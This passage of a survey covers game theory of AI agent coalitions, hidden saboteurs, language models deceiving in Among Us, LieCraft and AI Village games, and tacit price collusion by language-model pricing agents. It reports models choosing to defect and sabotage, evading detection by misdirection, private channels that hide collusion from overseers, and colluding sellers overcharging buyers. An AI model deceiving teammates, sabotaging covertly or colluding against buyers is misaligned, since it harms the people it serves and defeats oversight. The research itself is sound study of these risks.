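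Without cryptography, the protocols need a private channel between every pair of agents. But agents' messages often pass through a platform that one company runs. If the agents trust that company, it could act as the mediator. Otherwise, they can encrypt their messages, but then they have to trust whoever vouches for the keys. Abraham and colleagues accept that this only moves the trust elsewhere, and that three companies could hire an auditing firm as their mediator. They expect their approach to be more useful on the internet, where groups form and change too quickly to find a mediator that everyone trusts. Private channels also make it harder for an overseer to notice collusion, which is a drawback for the agents' principals.

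Finally, the bounds are stated in numbers of players, and it is not obvious what counts as one player. The 2023 paper points out that one person may hold several identities online, which then count as a coalition. It is less clear how to count copies of one model, which may have different owners, tasks and information. Because they share the same training, an argument or fault that leads one copy to deviate could well affect the others.

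Suppose five of the ten agents run on the same model and would deviate together for gain, so k = 5. The most general guarantee would require 16 agents and the guarantee with punishment would require 11, so only the approximate guarantees that use cryptography would hold. If a shared fault made the five agents unpredictable instead, then t = 5, and cryptography would be enough only with a trusted key directory. If all ten agents ran on the same model and deviated together, no guarantee would hold.

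This may be too pessimistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, yet they did not always act together. But without good measurements of how often copies deviate together, a cautious designer would treat all the copies of a model as one coalition and limit their number. If ten agents ran on four models, with at most three copies of each, the most general guarantee would hold even if every copy of one model defected.

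## Teams and hidden saboteurs

Coalitions can be defensive, as when two guards coordinate against a burglar. The guards need to act together without letting the burglar predict what they will do. This is an *adversarial team game*, in which the teammates share a single payoff and one opponent wins whatever they lose. The problem is harder when some of the supposed teammates are saboteurs and the others do not know which.

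### What a shared secret is worth

Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails at the same moment. The team wins 1 if the teammates match each other and differ from the opponent, and 0 otherwise. If each teammate tosses its own fair coin, both coins land on the side the opponent didn't choose a quarter of the time, so the team wins 1/4 on average whatever the opponent does. Biased coins are no better, because if the teammates choose heads with probabilities p and q, they win an average of pq against tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) against heads, and the smaller of these is never above 1/4. But if they toss one fair coin in secret and both play the result, they always match, and they win half the time.

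A Nash equilibrium can leave the team with even less than 1/4. If all three players always choose heads, the team always loses, but neither teammate can improve the result alone, because switching to tails would only break the match. So even in a game this small, the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the best, as Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*.

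The *team-maxmin equilibrium*, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997, gives the most that a team can secure when its members randomise separately. If players 1 to n − 1 form the team and player n is the opponent, the team's value is

v = max over s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ of [ min over aₙ of u(s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, aₙ) ],

where each s is one teammate's mixed strategy, aₙ is the opponent's action and u is the team's payoff. In the coin game, v is 1/4. This is always the best Nash equilibrium for the team, but finding it is intractable in general. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, give a method that reaches some approximate Nash equilibrium by gradual improvement, though it may be a much worse one.

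The order of commitment matters in team games, but not in two-player zero-sum games. If the opponent in the coin game had to fix its odds first, it would do best to toss a fair coin. The teammates could then both choose heads and win half the time, without any shared secret.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defines two further versions of the equilibrium. With *correlation*, teammates can agree on a joint random plan before the game but cannot talk during it. With *communication*, they can also exchange information as they play. Suppose a burglar picks one of two doors, a lookout sees which, and two guards win only if both go to that door. If the lookout can radio the guards, they always win. If the guards can only agree on a random door beforehand, they win half the time, and if each picks a door separately at random, they win a quarter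 of the time.

The *price of uncorrelation* is the team's value with correlation divided by its value without. It is 2 in the coin game. For n players, including the opponent, with m actions each, Basilico and colleagues prove that the price never exceeds mⁿ⁻² and that some games reach this limit. With five teammates and three actions each, the limit is 81. However, Celli and Gatti measured an extremely small loss in randomly generated games. Random games presumably seldom depend on exact matching, so this result is weak evidence that the loss would be small in a task that does.

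An owner can easily correlate its agents' actions by giving them the same secret list of random numbers before they start. This works only if the owner knows which agents to trust with the list.

### When teammates do not know each other

In a *hidden-role game*, a minority of the players are secretly saboteurs. They know who is on which side, but the other players do not. Examples include the party game Mafia and a computer network in which an attacker secretly controls some of the machines. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the first general theory of these games.

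The team-maxmin equilibrium requires fixed teams, but in a hidden-role game teams are assigned at random. Carminati and colleagues therefore split every player in two. Player 3 becomes 3⁺, who acts if player 3 is honest, and 3⁻, who acts if player 3 is a saboteur. The pluses form one team and the minuses the other. Both halves send messages under the name "player 3", so the other players cannot tell from the signature which half is acting. This turns five players into ten, or into six if one attacker controls all the saboteurs, since the minuses then merge into a single opponent. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is a team-maxmin equilibrium of the split game.

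The honest side has to commit to its strategy first, so that the saboteurs know it and can pretend to be honest. If the saboteurs committed first, the honest players could agree on a long random password and all announce it at the same moment in the first round. The saboteurs would have fixed their strategy without knowing the password, so they would fail to announce it and their roles would no longer be hidden.

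Even a trivial shared secret can have a large effect. Suppose three players, one of them a saboteur, vote to elect one of themselves, and the elected player's side wins. The saboteur can behave exactly like the others, so the honest side does no better than electing someone at random, which succeeds two times in three. Now suppose the two honest players have role cards of different colours, one red and one blue, which have no meaning in the game, and all three players announce a colour at once. Whether the saboteur says "red" or "blue", it matches one honest player, so the player who announced the other colour must be honest. The honest players can elect that player and always win.

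### Computing the best honest strategy

Carminati and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute the exact value of a hidden-role game in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a power of the game's size. The result requires a fixed number of players, a private channel between every pair of players, and saboteurs who make up less than half of the group and are coordinated by a single controller.

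The proof starts with a mediator that everyone knows to be honest. Honest players report all they know to the mediator and follow its recommendations. Saboteurs can lie, but only by sending reports that an honest player might have sent, since anything else would give them away. This leaves a zero-sum game between the mediator and the coordinated saboteurs, which existing methods can solve efficiently. The honest players can then replace the mediator with secret sharing, as in the previous section. A game of polynomial size can still be very large. If the original game has a million positions and two saboteurs, the new one may have up to 10¹⁸ positions.

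Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the problem when there are no private channels or when the saboteurs have to act separately. Separate saboteurs are no stronger than coordinated ones, but the best strategy against them is harder to calculate.

Another example from Carminati and colleagues shows the value of private channels. Five players, one of them a saboteur, each choose 0 or 1, and the honest side wins only if all five match. If everyone chooses at random, the honest side wins 1 time in 16. Public discussion does not help, because the saboteur hears it and can choose whichever digit the others are less likely to choose.

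With private channels, the honest side can win 1 time in 6. The mediator picks at random from the 12 strings of five binary digits in which at most one digit differs from the rest, and tells each player only its own digit. A saboteur that hears "0" knows that six strings are equally likely. In four of them, the other players' digits already disagree and the honest side loses. In the remaining two, the other players all have 0 or all have 1, and the saboteur can spoil only one of these, so the honest side wins in one of the six. The mediator includes strings with a mismatched digit because, if it always gave everyone the same digit, the saboteur would know the others' choices and choose the opposite.

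### Avalon

The Resistance: Avalon is a popular hidden-role game. With five or six players, two are saboteurs. In each of five rounds, a leader proposes some players for a mission and everyone votes on the proposal. Any saboteur on the mission can make it fail. The honest side needs three successful missions.

Special roles change the balance. Merlin is an honest player who knows who the saboteurs are, but the saboteurs also win if they identify Merlin at the end. Mordred is a saboteur whom Merlin cannot see. Percival, who is honest, knows that two particular players are Merlin and the saboteur Morgana, but not which is which. The honest side's chances of winning under the best play are:

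| Special roles | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | too large to solve |

With the informant Merlin alone, the honest side wins as often as it would if it always won the missions and the saboteurs then had to guess which of the three or four honest players was Merlin. Adding one saboteur who is hidden from Merlin removes much of this advantage.

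If both saboteurs are Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing, but the honest side in a five-player game still wins 27.8% of the time. It wins 30% without Merlin, and the one-in-three chance that the saboteurs guess Merlin correctly would reduce that to 20%. The honest side does better than 20% because one of its players has a distinctive card, which helps in the same way as the red and blue cards did.

These figures are upper limits on what the honest side can achieve. Real play may fall well short of them, because they assume private channels and cryptographic protocols that friends playing together would not use. Carminati and colleagues expect most of the optimal strategies to be too hard for people to understand, since the winning chances include fractions such as 731/1782. For games with only public talk, they leave open whether any finite calculation can find the value.

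They also define the *price of hidden roles*, which is the honest side's value when the teams are known, divided by its value when they are hidden. For games that the honest side would be certain to win with known teams, the worst-case price is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely division into teams. The honest players can guess that division and play as if it were correct, so they win with probability at least p. They can do no better in a game where they only have to name the teams.

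With two saboteurs among five players, ten divisions into teams are equally likely, and hiding the teams reduces the honest side's expected payoff by a factor of 10 in the worst case. In Avalon without special roles, the factor is only about 3.3 because players learn from failed missions. Adding Merlin lowers it to 1. The saboteurs could guess Merlin one time in three even if everyone knew the teams, so hiding the teams doesn't reduce the honest side's payoff any further.

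### Training for a corrupted teammate

Most real team problems are too complicated to solve exactly, so researchers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Agents trained together this way usually learn to rely on one another, which makes the team fragile if one member breaks down or falls under an attacker's control.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, treat whether an agent is corrupted as information hidden from the other agents. Each agent starts an episode as either sound (type 0) or corrupted (type 1), and an attacker chooses the actions of any corrupted agent. According to Li and colleagues, earlier methods prepared for the whole range of types using only the initial odds, which tends to make agents too cautious. In their method, each agent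 keeps updating its belief about who is corrupted and acts on its latest belief.

Suppose a robot can lift a crate with a partner or work alone. Lifting earns 10 with a sound partner and loses 20 with a corrupted one, while working alone earns 2. If 30% of partners are corrupted, lifting earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so a robot that knows only these odds always works alone. Suppose the robot can first give a test signal, which sound partners obey 90% of the time and corrupted ones 50%. If the partner obeys, the chance that it is corrupted falls to 19%, and lifting earns 4.2 on average. If the partner disobeys, the chance rises to 68%, and the robot works alone. The test raises the robot's average earnings from 2 to 3.7.

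Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, acting on updated beliefs works at least as well against the worst possible attacker as acting on the initial odds. The proof relies on beliefs eventually settling on the truth. If a corrupted partner obeyed test signals as often as a sound one, the robot would learn nothing until the crate was in the air.

During training, the attacker learns faster than the defenders, so the defenders always practise against a near-worst-case attacker. Li and colleagues tested the trained defenders in a small matrix game, a foraging task for four agents and a battle in the video game StarCraft II. Against the worst-case attacker, the defenders did about as well as agents that were told who was corrupted. Their average score across several kinds of attack and malfunction was about 6% higher than that of the other methods in the first two settings and 25% higher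 in the battle.

The other methods' failures show how an agent can mislead its teammates without sending any messages. In one battle, a corrupted unit moved away and drew two teammates after it, leaving a third to face three enemies. In another, two damaged units apparently mistook the corrupted unit's advance for help and retreated, which exposed a weaker ally.

These experiments allowed only one corrupted agent per episode. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained a policy for groups of six in which up to four could defect, and tested it against coalitions of defectors sharing one policy. The policy remained robust, and a lone free-rider was the hardest case because larger coalitions left less cooperation to exploit. Three methods of generating training opponents worked about equally well. But these defectors aimed to get a larger share for themselves. Saboteurs whose goal is to make the team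 fail don't depend on others cooperating, so adding more of them could well do more harm.

In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper about teams of drones, Imani and Lan (2026) object that designers often assume faults are independent and average out, which would make redundancy a good defence. A coordinated attacker could instead introduce small, plausible errors at moments such as handovers, until the drones held incompatible beliefs although none had visibly failed. The paper presents no experiments, so the size of this danger is unknown.

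### Language models as impostors

Language models can play hidden-role games without special training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the video game *Among Us*, in which five crewmates try to complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them. After someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The prompts contained the rules but no suggestions on how to deceive.

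Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for deception, which rose when the model won as an impostor, and one for detection, which rose when it won as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, but were no better at detection than smaller and simpler models. The researchers concluded that advances in frontier models were improving deception more than detection.

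But an impostor can win without deceiving anyone, for example if the crewmates run out of time or if it kills enough of them before they hold a useful meeting. Later work suggests this matters a great deal. Milkowski (2026) analysed 1,100 games in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their chances of winning.

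Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured deception separately from winning by asking players what they believed at fixed points in each meeting. The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how well it identified impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated less with how well it survived (0.47) and only weakly with how well it deceived (0.22). Among models with downloadable weights, larger models were better at detection but not at deception. The larger proprietary models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also better at detection than their smaller counterparts but hardly any better at deception.

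This is close to the opposite of the 2025 conclusion, and Mirakhor's measure is better here because it records what deception is supposed to change. The result does not show that capable models are poor deceivers in general. In games among copies of one model, impostors survived least when the model was best at detection, as expected when a better liar also faces better detectors.

### LieCraft and the AI Village

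Among Us assigns the role of impostor, so it cannot show whether a model would choose to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect, and defectors learn everyone's role. The players then put down cards that help or harm the mission, discuss the result and may accuse someone. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators do not catch them. Even five honest players would put down three harmful cards about 9% of the time through bad luck, so a defector can blame harmful cards on chance.

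Twelve models played more than 1,000 games under ten themes with the same underlying rules. In the hospital theme, for instance, defectors secretly favour certain patients. The share of choices in which a model cooperated varied widely:

| | Fantasy | Hospital | Policing | Criminal | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 97% | 86% | 57% | 88% |
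| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 79% | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 36% | 12% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 16% | 20% |

Claude defected least but succeeded most often when it did, winning nearly half the time. Gemini was the best at identifying defectors. Across the twelve models, those that accused more accurately also tended to sabotage more successfully, so Olson and colleagues conclude that the two abilities develop together. All of these models are well behind the current ones.

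Outright falsehoods accounted for at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive remarks. Most models relied on steering the discussion, and some on shifting blame. This agrees with Milkowski's finding and with the preference for misdirection that Starace and Soule reported in their dungeon game.

Gemma and DeepSeek defected much more often without the safety training that makes models refuse requests, while Qwen and Llama changed less. Removing this training also made the models worse at achieving their aims.

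The AI Village, a project in which agents work together in a public group chat, ran a less controlled experiment. Twelve agents developed a role-playing game, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Those that rolled a 1 were saboteurs for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote suspects out.

In Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each inserted an egg undetected on their second attempt. The group caught Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1, so they were never saboteurs. Two successes among six saboteurs are weak evidence of how the models compare.

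The false alarms may be more instructive. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but it had technical problems and was unusually quiet, which made the other agents suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found the word "egg" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written, and every other agent voted with it. As with the three inspectors, the unanimous vote was weak evidence because the voters relied on one source. Agents also mistook clumsy work for sabotage, so a group with some weak members may be especially prone to false alarms.

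### Games that reward lying

One objection to these experiments is that parlour games reward lying by design. An impostor that lies is playing properly, and nobody would call a person dishonest for doing the same. Olson and colleagues call this problem the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space in which ordinary social rules are suspended. A model that recognises a famous game may act out its conventions or repeat advice from online strategy guides.

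Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that other tests of deception are worse. Most of them dictate what the model says, or force a situation or persona on it and make it lie under pressure. In a game, the model has to work out for itself that deception would help and how to deceive.

LieCraft addresses this objection by letting the model choose its role and replacing the fantasy setting with realistic ones. The results partly support the objection. Nearly all of Claude's defections came in the fantasy theme, which looks most like a game, and the criminal theme, where cooperating means committing a crime. In the other eight themes, Claude cooperated at least 98% of the time. Its results therefore only weakly support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that all the models willingly adopt unethical roles.

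But games do not always exaggerate dishonesty, so one cannot correct for the magic circle by assuming they do. Gemma cooperated in 85% of its fantasy missions and only 12% of its policing ones. The realistic themes also still award points for sabotage, so a model that defects may just be trying to score points. Multiplying every reward by ten changed most models' choices little, but this does not rule out that explanation, because the same role still earns more points.

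The objection is strongest when these games are used to measure how inclined models are to deceive. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to be a saboteur and called its decision ethical, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both later played the role without hesitation. A refusal rate from such an experiment would therefore depend heavily on the day it was measured. The objection is weaker when the games are used to measure what a model can do if it tries to deceive, which is what the designer of a safeguard needs to know.

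*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language models playing Avalon, points out that experimenters know every player's role in a game, so they can measure exactly how often players detect a saboteur. But text-only games leave out deception through movement and action, like that which misled the units in StarCraft. *Lies We Can See* (2026) includes it by introducing a three-dimensional version of Among Us, built in Minecraft.

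Known roles can also make detection look easier than it is. Crewmates in Among Us rarely lie, so a detector could score well by recognising the impostor without recognising lies. To test detectors that read a model's internal activity, *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore added 1,616 statements in which crewmates lied on the experimenters' instructions.

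## Price collusion without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without lying, exchanging messages or agreeing on anything if each expects that undercutting the others would lose it more money later than it gains today. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### When a high price sustains itself

The two metal sellers in the first section could hold a price of $96 if each gave the next round a weight of at least 0.4 relative to the present one. The same reasoning works for any set of profits. Let C be a seller's profit per round while everyone keeps the price high, D its profit in a round when it alone undercuts, and P its profit per round once the others punish it with low prices. If the punishment lasts forever, a seller does at least as well by keeping the price high when

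C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Suppose a seller earns 10 per round by cooperating, 18 in the round when it undercuts, and 4 in every later round as punishment. Undercutting earns it 8 more now but 6 less in each later round, so it has no reason to undercut if it values each round at least 8/14, or about 0.57, as much as the one before.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose n identical sellers split a monopoly profit of 1 each round. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole profit for one round, after which the price stays at cost and no seller earns a profit. Then C = 1/n, D = 1 and P = 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

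A business that changes its prices daily should pass these thresholds easily, since even at 5% interest a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. It may be harder to make sure that somebody notices an undercut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, suppose that a rival detects one with probability ρ, which changes the condition to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − P)).

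If the rival notices a price cut half the time, the patience threshold in the example with profits of 10, 18 and 4 rises from 0.57 to 0.73. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough to sustain collusion.

Passing the threshold makes a high price possible but not inevitable. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. The theory does not predict which equilibrium a pair of sellers will reach, so researchers use simulated markets to study this.

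### From learning programs to language models

The standard experiment comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller's program kept a table of 3,375 entries, which estimated long-run profit for every combination of both sellers' last prices and its own next price. After each round, the program moved the entry for the price it had just chosen towards the profit it had earned plus the discounted value of the highest estimate for the next round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, less often as time went on.

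The sellers settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They responded to an undercut by lowering their prices for a while and then returning to the high price, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

Learning to collude took the pricing programs about 1.5 million rounds, as Luo, Schoepflin and Wang note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026). Sellers who changed their prices every hour would need about 170 years, and would lose money on random prices for much of that time. When researchers gave trained programs new partners, the high prices faded and came back only after about 40,000 rounds.

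Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not win every customer. With prices scaled so that a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was $1.92. By the condition above, sellers could hold the monopoly price if they valued the next round's profit at about 0.39 or more of the current round's.

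Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its rival was also a program. The two agents could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit, then ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the "profit" version, they warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" version, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that an agent usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. They ran each version 21 times.

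With the undercutting ending, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit ending produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the profit ending also said that a lower price would sell more, in 20 out of 20 trials, so the reminder about sales gave agents no new information. A third version, which told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, also averaged $1.69, although impatience should make high prices harder to maintain.

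In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged $1.79. Each seller earned 27.19 a round on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Two sellers who both charged $1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so the average must include runs where the sellers priced unevenly or badly.

### What holds the price up

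Fish and colleagues suggest that the agents held back from price cuts partly to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those treated them as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

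This is good evidence that the plans influence the prices, but the effect is small, at less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It does not show that someone could detect collusion by reading an agent's plans, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that such monitoring fails.

If the fear is justified, agents should punish undercutting. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and more so with the profit ending. They see this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But when a rival cut its price by 10 cents for one round, an agent with the profit ending cut its own by about 1 cent on average. About half of any change in the agent's price carried over to the next round, so its cuts added up to about 2 cents over all later rounds.

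The average response to a price cut took back only about a fifth of the gain, which is too little to deter anyone. At the monopoly price, the sellers' joint profit is at its peak, so whatever one seller gains from a small cut, the other loses. To take the gain back, the other seller's later cuts would have to add up to about the same size as the first. A large cut might have provoked a much stronger reaction, which an average over mostly ordinary price changes would not reveal.

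### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each specializing in a different product. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two agents decide how much of each of two products to make. One agent could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other agent had the opposite costs. Each price started at $100 and fell by $1 for every two units the agents produced between them.

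In the one-off equilibrium, each seller makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each seller earns about $1,444. If each instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. A seller that went back into its rival's market could earn an extra $200 for one round. Under the same condition as before, neither would do so if it weighted the next round at 0.36 or more.

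In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each seller ended up alone in one market. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, fell to about 73% of its level in the one-off equilibrium. Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market after leaving it, and infer that the agents understood a return would provoke retaliation.

A simpler explanation is that the agents followed a hint in the prompt, which told them that making very little of a product, or even none, might be justified if this raised profits, "especially when marginal costs are high". An agent that followed this hint would leave the market where its costs were higher, even without considering retaliation. GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets when the costs were $49 and $50, so a large cost difference is not necessary, but those agents had the same hint.

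Dividing a market is also not enough to harm buyers, because a lone seller may keep producing a lot. Lin and colleagues tested six models, pairing each with itself. Many divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to leave buyers worse off.

### When the sellers differ

Rival businesses are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the same market as Fish and colleagues and a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. "Patient" agents had instructions to weight the next round at 0.95, and "short-sighted" ones to ignore the future. Each row gives the average of ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds:

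| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
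| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Differences in patience and information between agents lowered prices a good deal, as their theoretical model predicts, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The last rows make larger markets look more competitive than they were because all the percentages are relative to $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. With the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels.

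A smaller test with GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each kind, also casts doubt on the idea that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. Two patient agents set an average price of $2.31. The price fell to $2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to $2.09 when only one could see its rival's past prices, but both figures are above the monopoly price of $1.92 and far above competitive prices.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four companies in markets with four sellers, where the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Where the row and column are the same model, all four sellers used it. In the other cells, two sellers used the row's model and two used the column's.

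| | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **Gemini** | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | −0.04 | 0.35 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

With one seller on each model, the figure was 0.02. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mixing models therefore did not reliably reduce profits, and which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, unless GPT was in the market. A high opening price therefore tended to lead to a high final price.

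Sellers in the all-GPT markets asked $2.62 on average, a price so high that it drove away many customers and left the sellers with lower profits than they would have earned in competition.

The seller that kept the price up also tended to earn less than those that followed it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek's sellers charged 6 cents less than Gemini's and earned 0.87 on the same scale, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking of companies may not hold for their stronger models.

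How an owner sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where competition should push the price down almost to cost. Agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose how often to use each price moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves.

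Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that sellers using Q-learning rarely all earned profits above the competitive level if their programs had even slightly different settings, such as different learning rates. High prices became easier to reach again when a program also learned to model its rivals' behaviour.

### Collusion, failure to learn or artefact

Calling these results collusion, in the sense that worries competition authorities, means making four claims: prices are above the competitive level, a seller could gain by cutting its price, the expectation of retaliation keeps it from doing so, and real markets are similar enough for the same thing to happen there.

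The claim about prices has the best support, at least for language models. The evidence for older learning programs is more mixed. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard ones in every combination, and after ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. Long training therefore does not lead every program to charge high prices.

Sellers often could have gained by cutting their prices, but this can be evidence against collusion as well as for it. According to Lee, critics of the Q-learning experiments argue that programs may keep prices high because they have not explored enough to discover that a cut would pay. Similarly, in 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, all four sellers opened at $3.00 and stayed there, each earning less than half of what it would have earned in competition. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but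 it was a mistake that hurt both buyers and sellers.

The all-Claude markets look more like collusion, since prices settled between $1.75 and $2.25 and sellers earned most of the monopoly profit. Yet a seller that cut its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others held theirs would have raised its profit by about 70% for that round. No seller did this, possibly because each expected the others to respond with cuts of their own. But after round 30, Claude sellers across all the markets lowered their price in the round after a new undercut only 18% of the time, and Gemini sellers 22%. Many of these undercuts may have been too small to prompt a response. Even so, a seller that experimented would probably have found that undercutting raised its profit, so failure to learn is a plausible explanation here too.

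Luo and colleagues also found little sign of retaliation that could hold prices up. Among pairs of pretrained policies, they found no credible threats, meaning punishments that a seller would want to carry out when the time came. They then modeled the owners' choice of program as a larger game. A strategy in this game combines a pretrained policy with a rule for adapting it during play, and the payoffs come from simulated matches over a limited number of rounds.

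When sellers had equal costs, every type of program tested, including language models, had at least one Nash equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Each owner could therefore choose an agent that keeps prices high, and none would gain by switching agents, even though the agents make no credible threats. When costs were unequal, collusion was much weaker if the owners chose sensibly. This is an important limit because most real competitors have unequal costs.

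Whether all this is "collusion" depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues use the word for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Bichler and colleagues avoid it because of its meaning in competition law. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' payoff definition, sellers near the monopoly price are at least weakly collusive, since they gain and buyers lose, but the sellers stuck at $3.00 are not, because they lose too. Strong collusion requires an equilibrium, and the weak responses to undercutting suggest that many of these markets were not in one. Buyers are overcharged either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, a regulator could make retaliation harder. If the sellers have just failed to explore other prices, better agents might lower prices without any intervention, or might learn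 to retaliate effectively.

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, with a few sellers, fixed costs, no new competitors, and buyers who follow a formula. Fish and colleagues still found prices above the competitive level when they made demand vary at random, gave one seller a better product, or gave the two sellers different prompts. These checks make it less likely that one detail of the simulation produced the high prices, but only evidence from real markets can show whether the finding matters outside the laboratory.

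### German petrol stations

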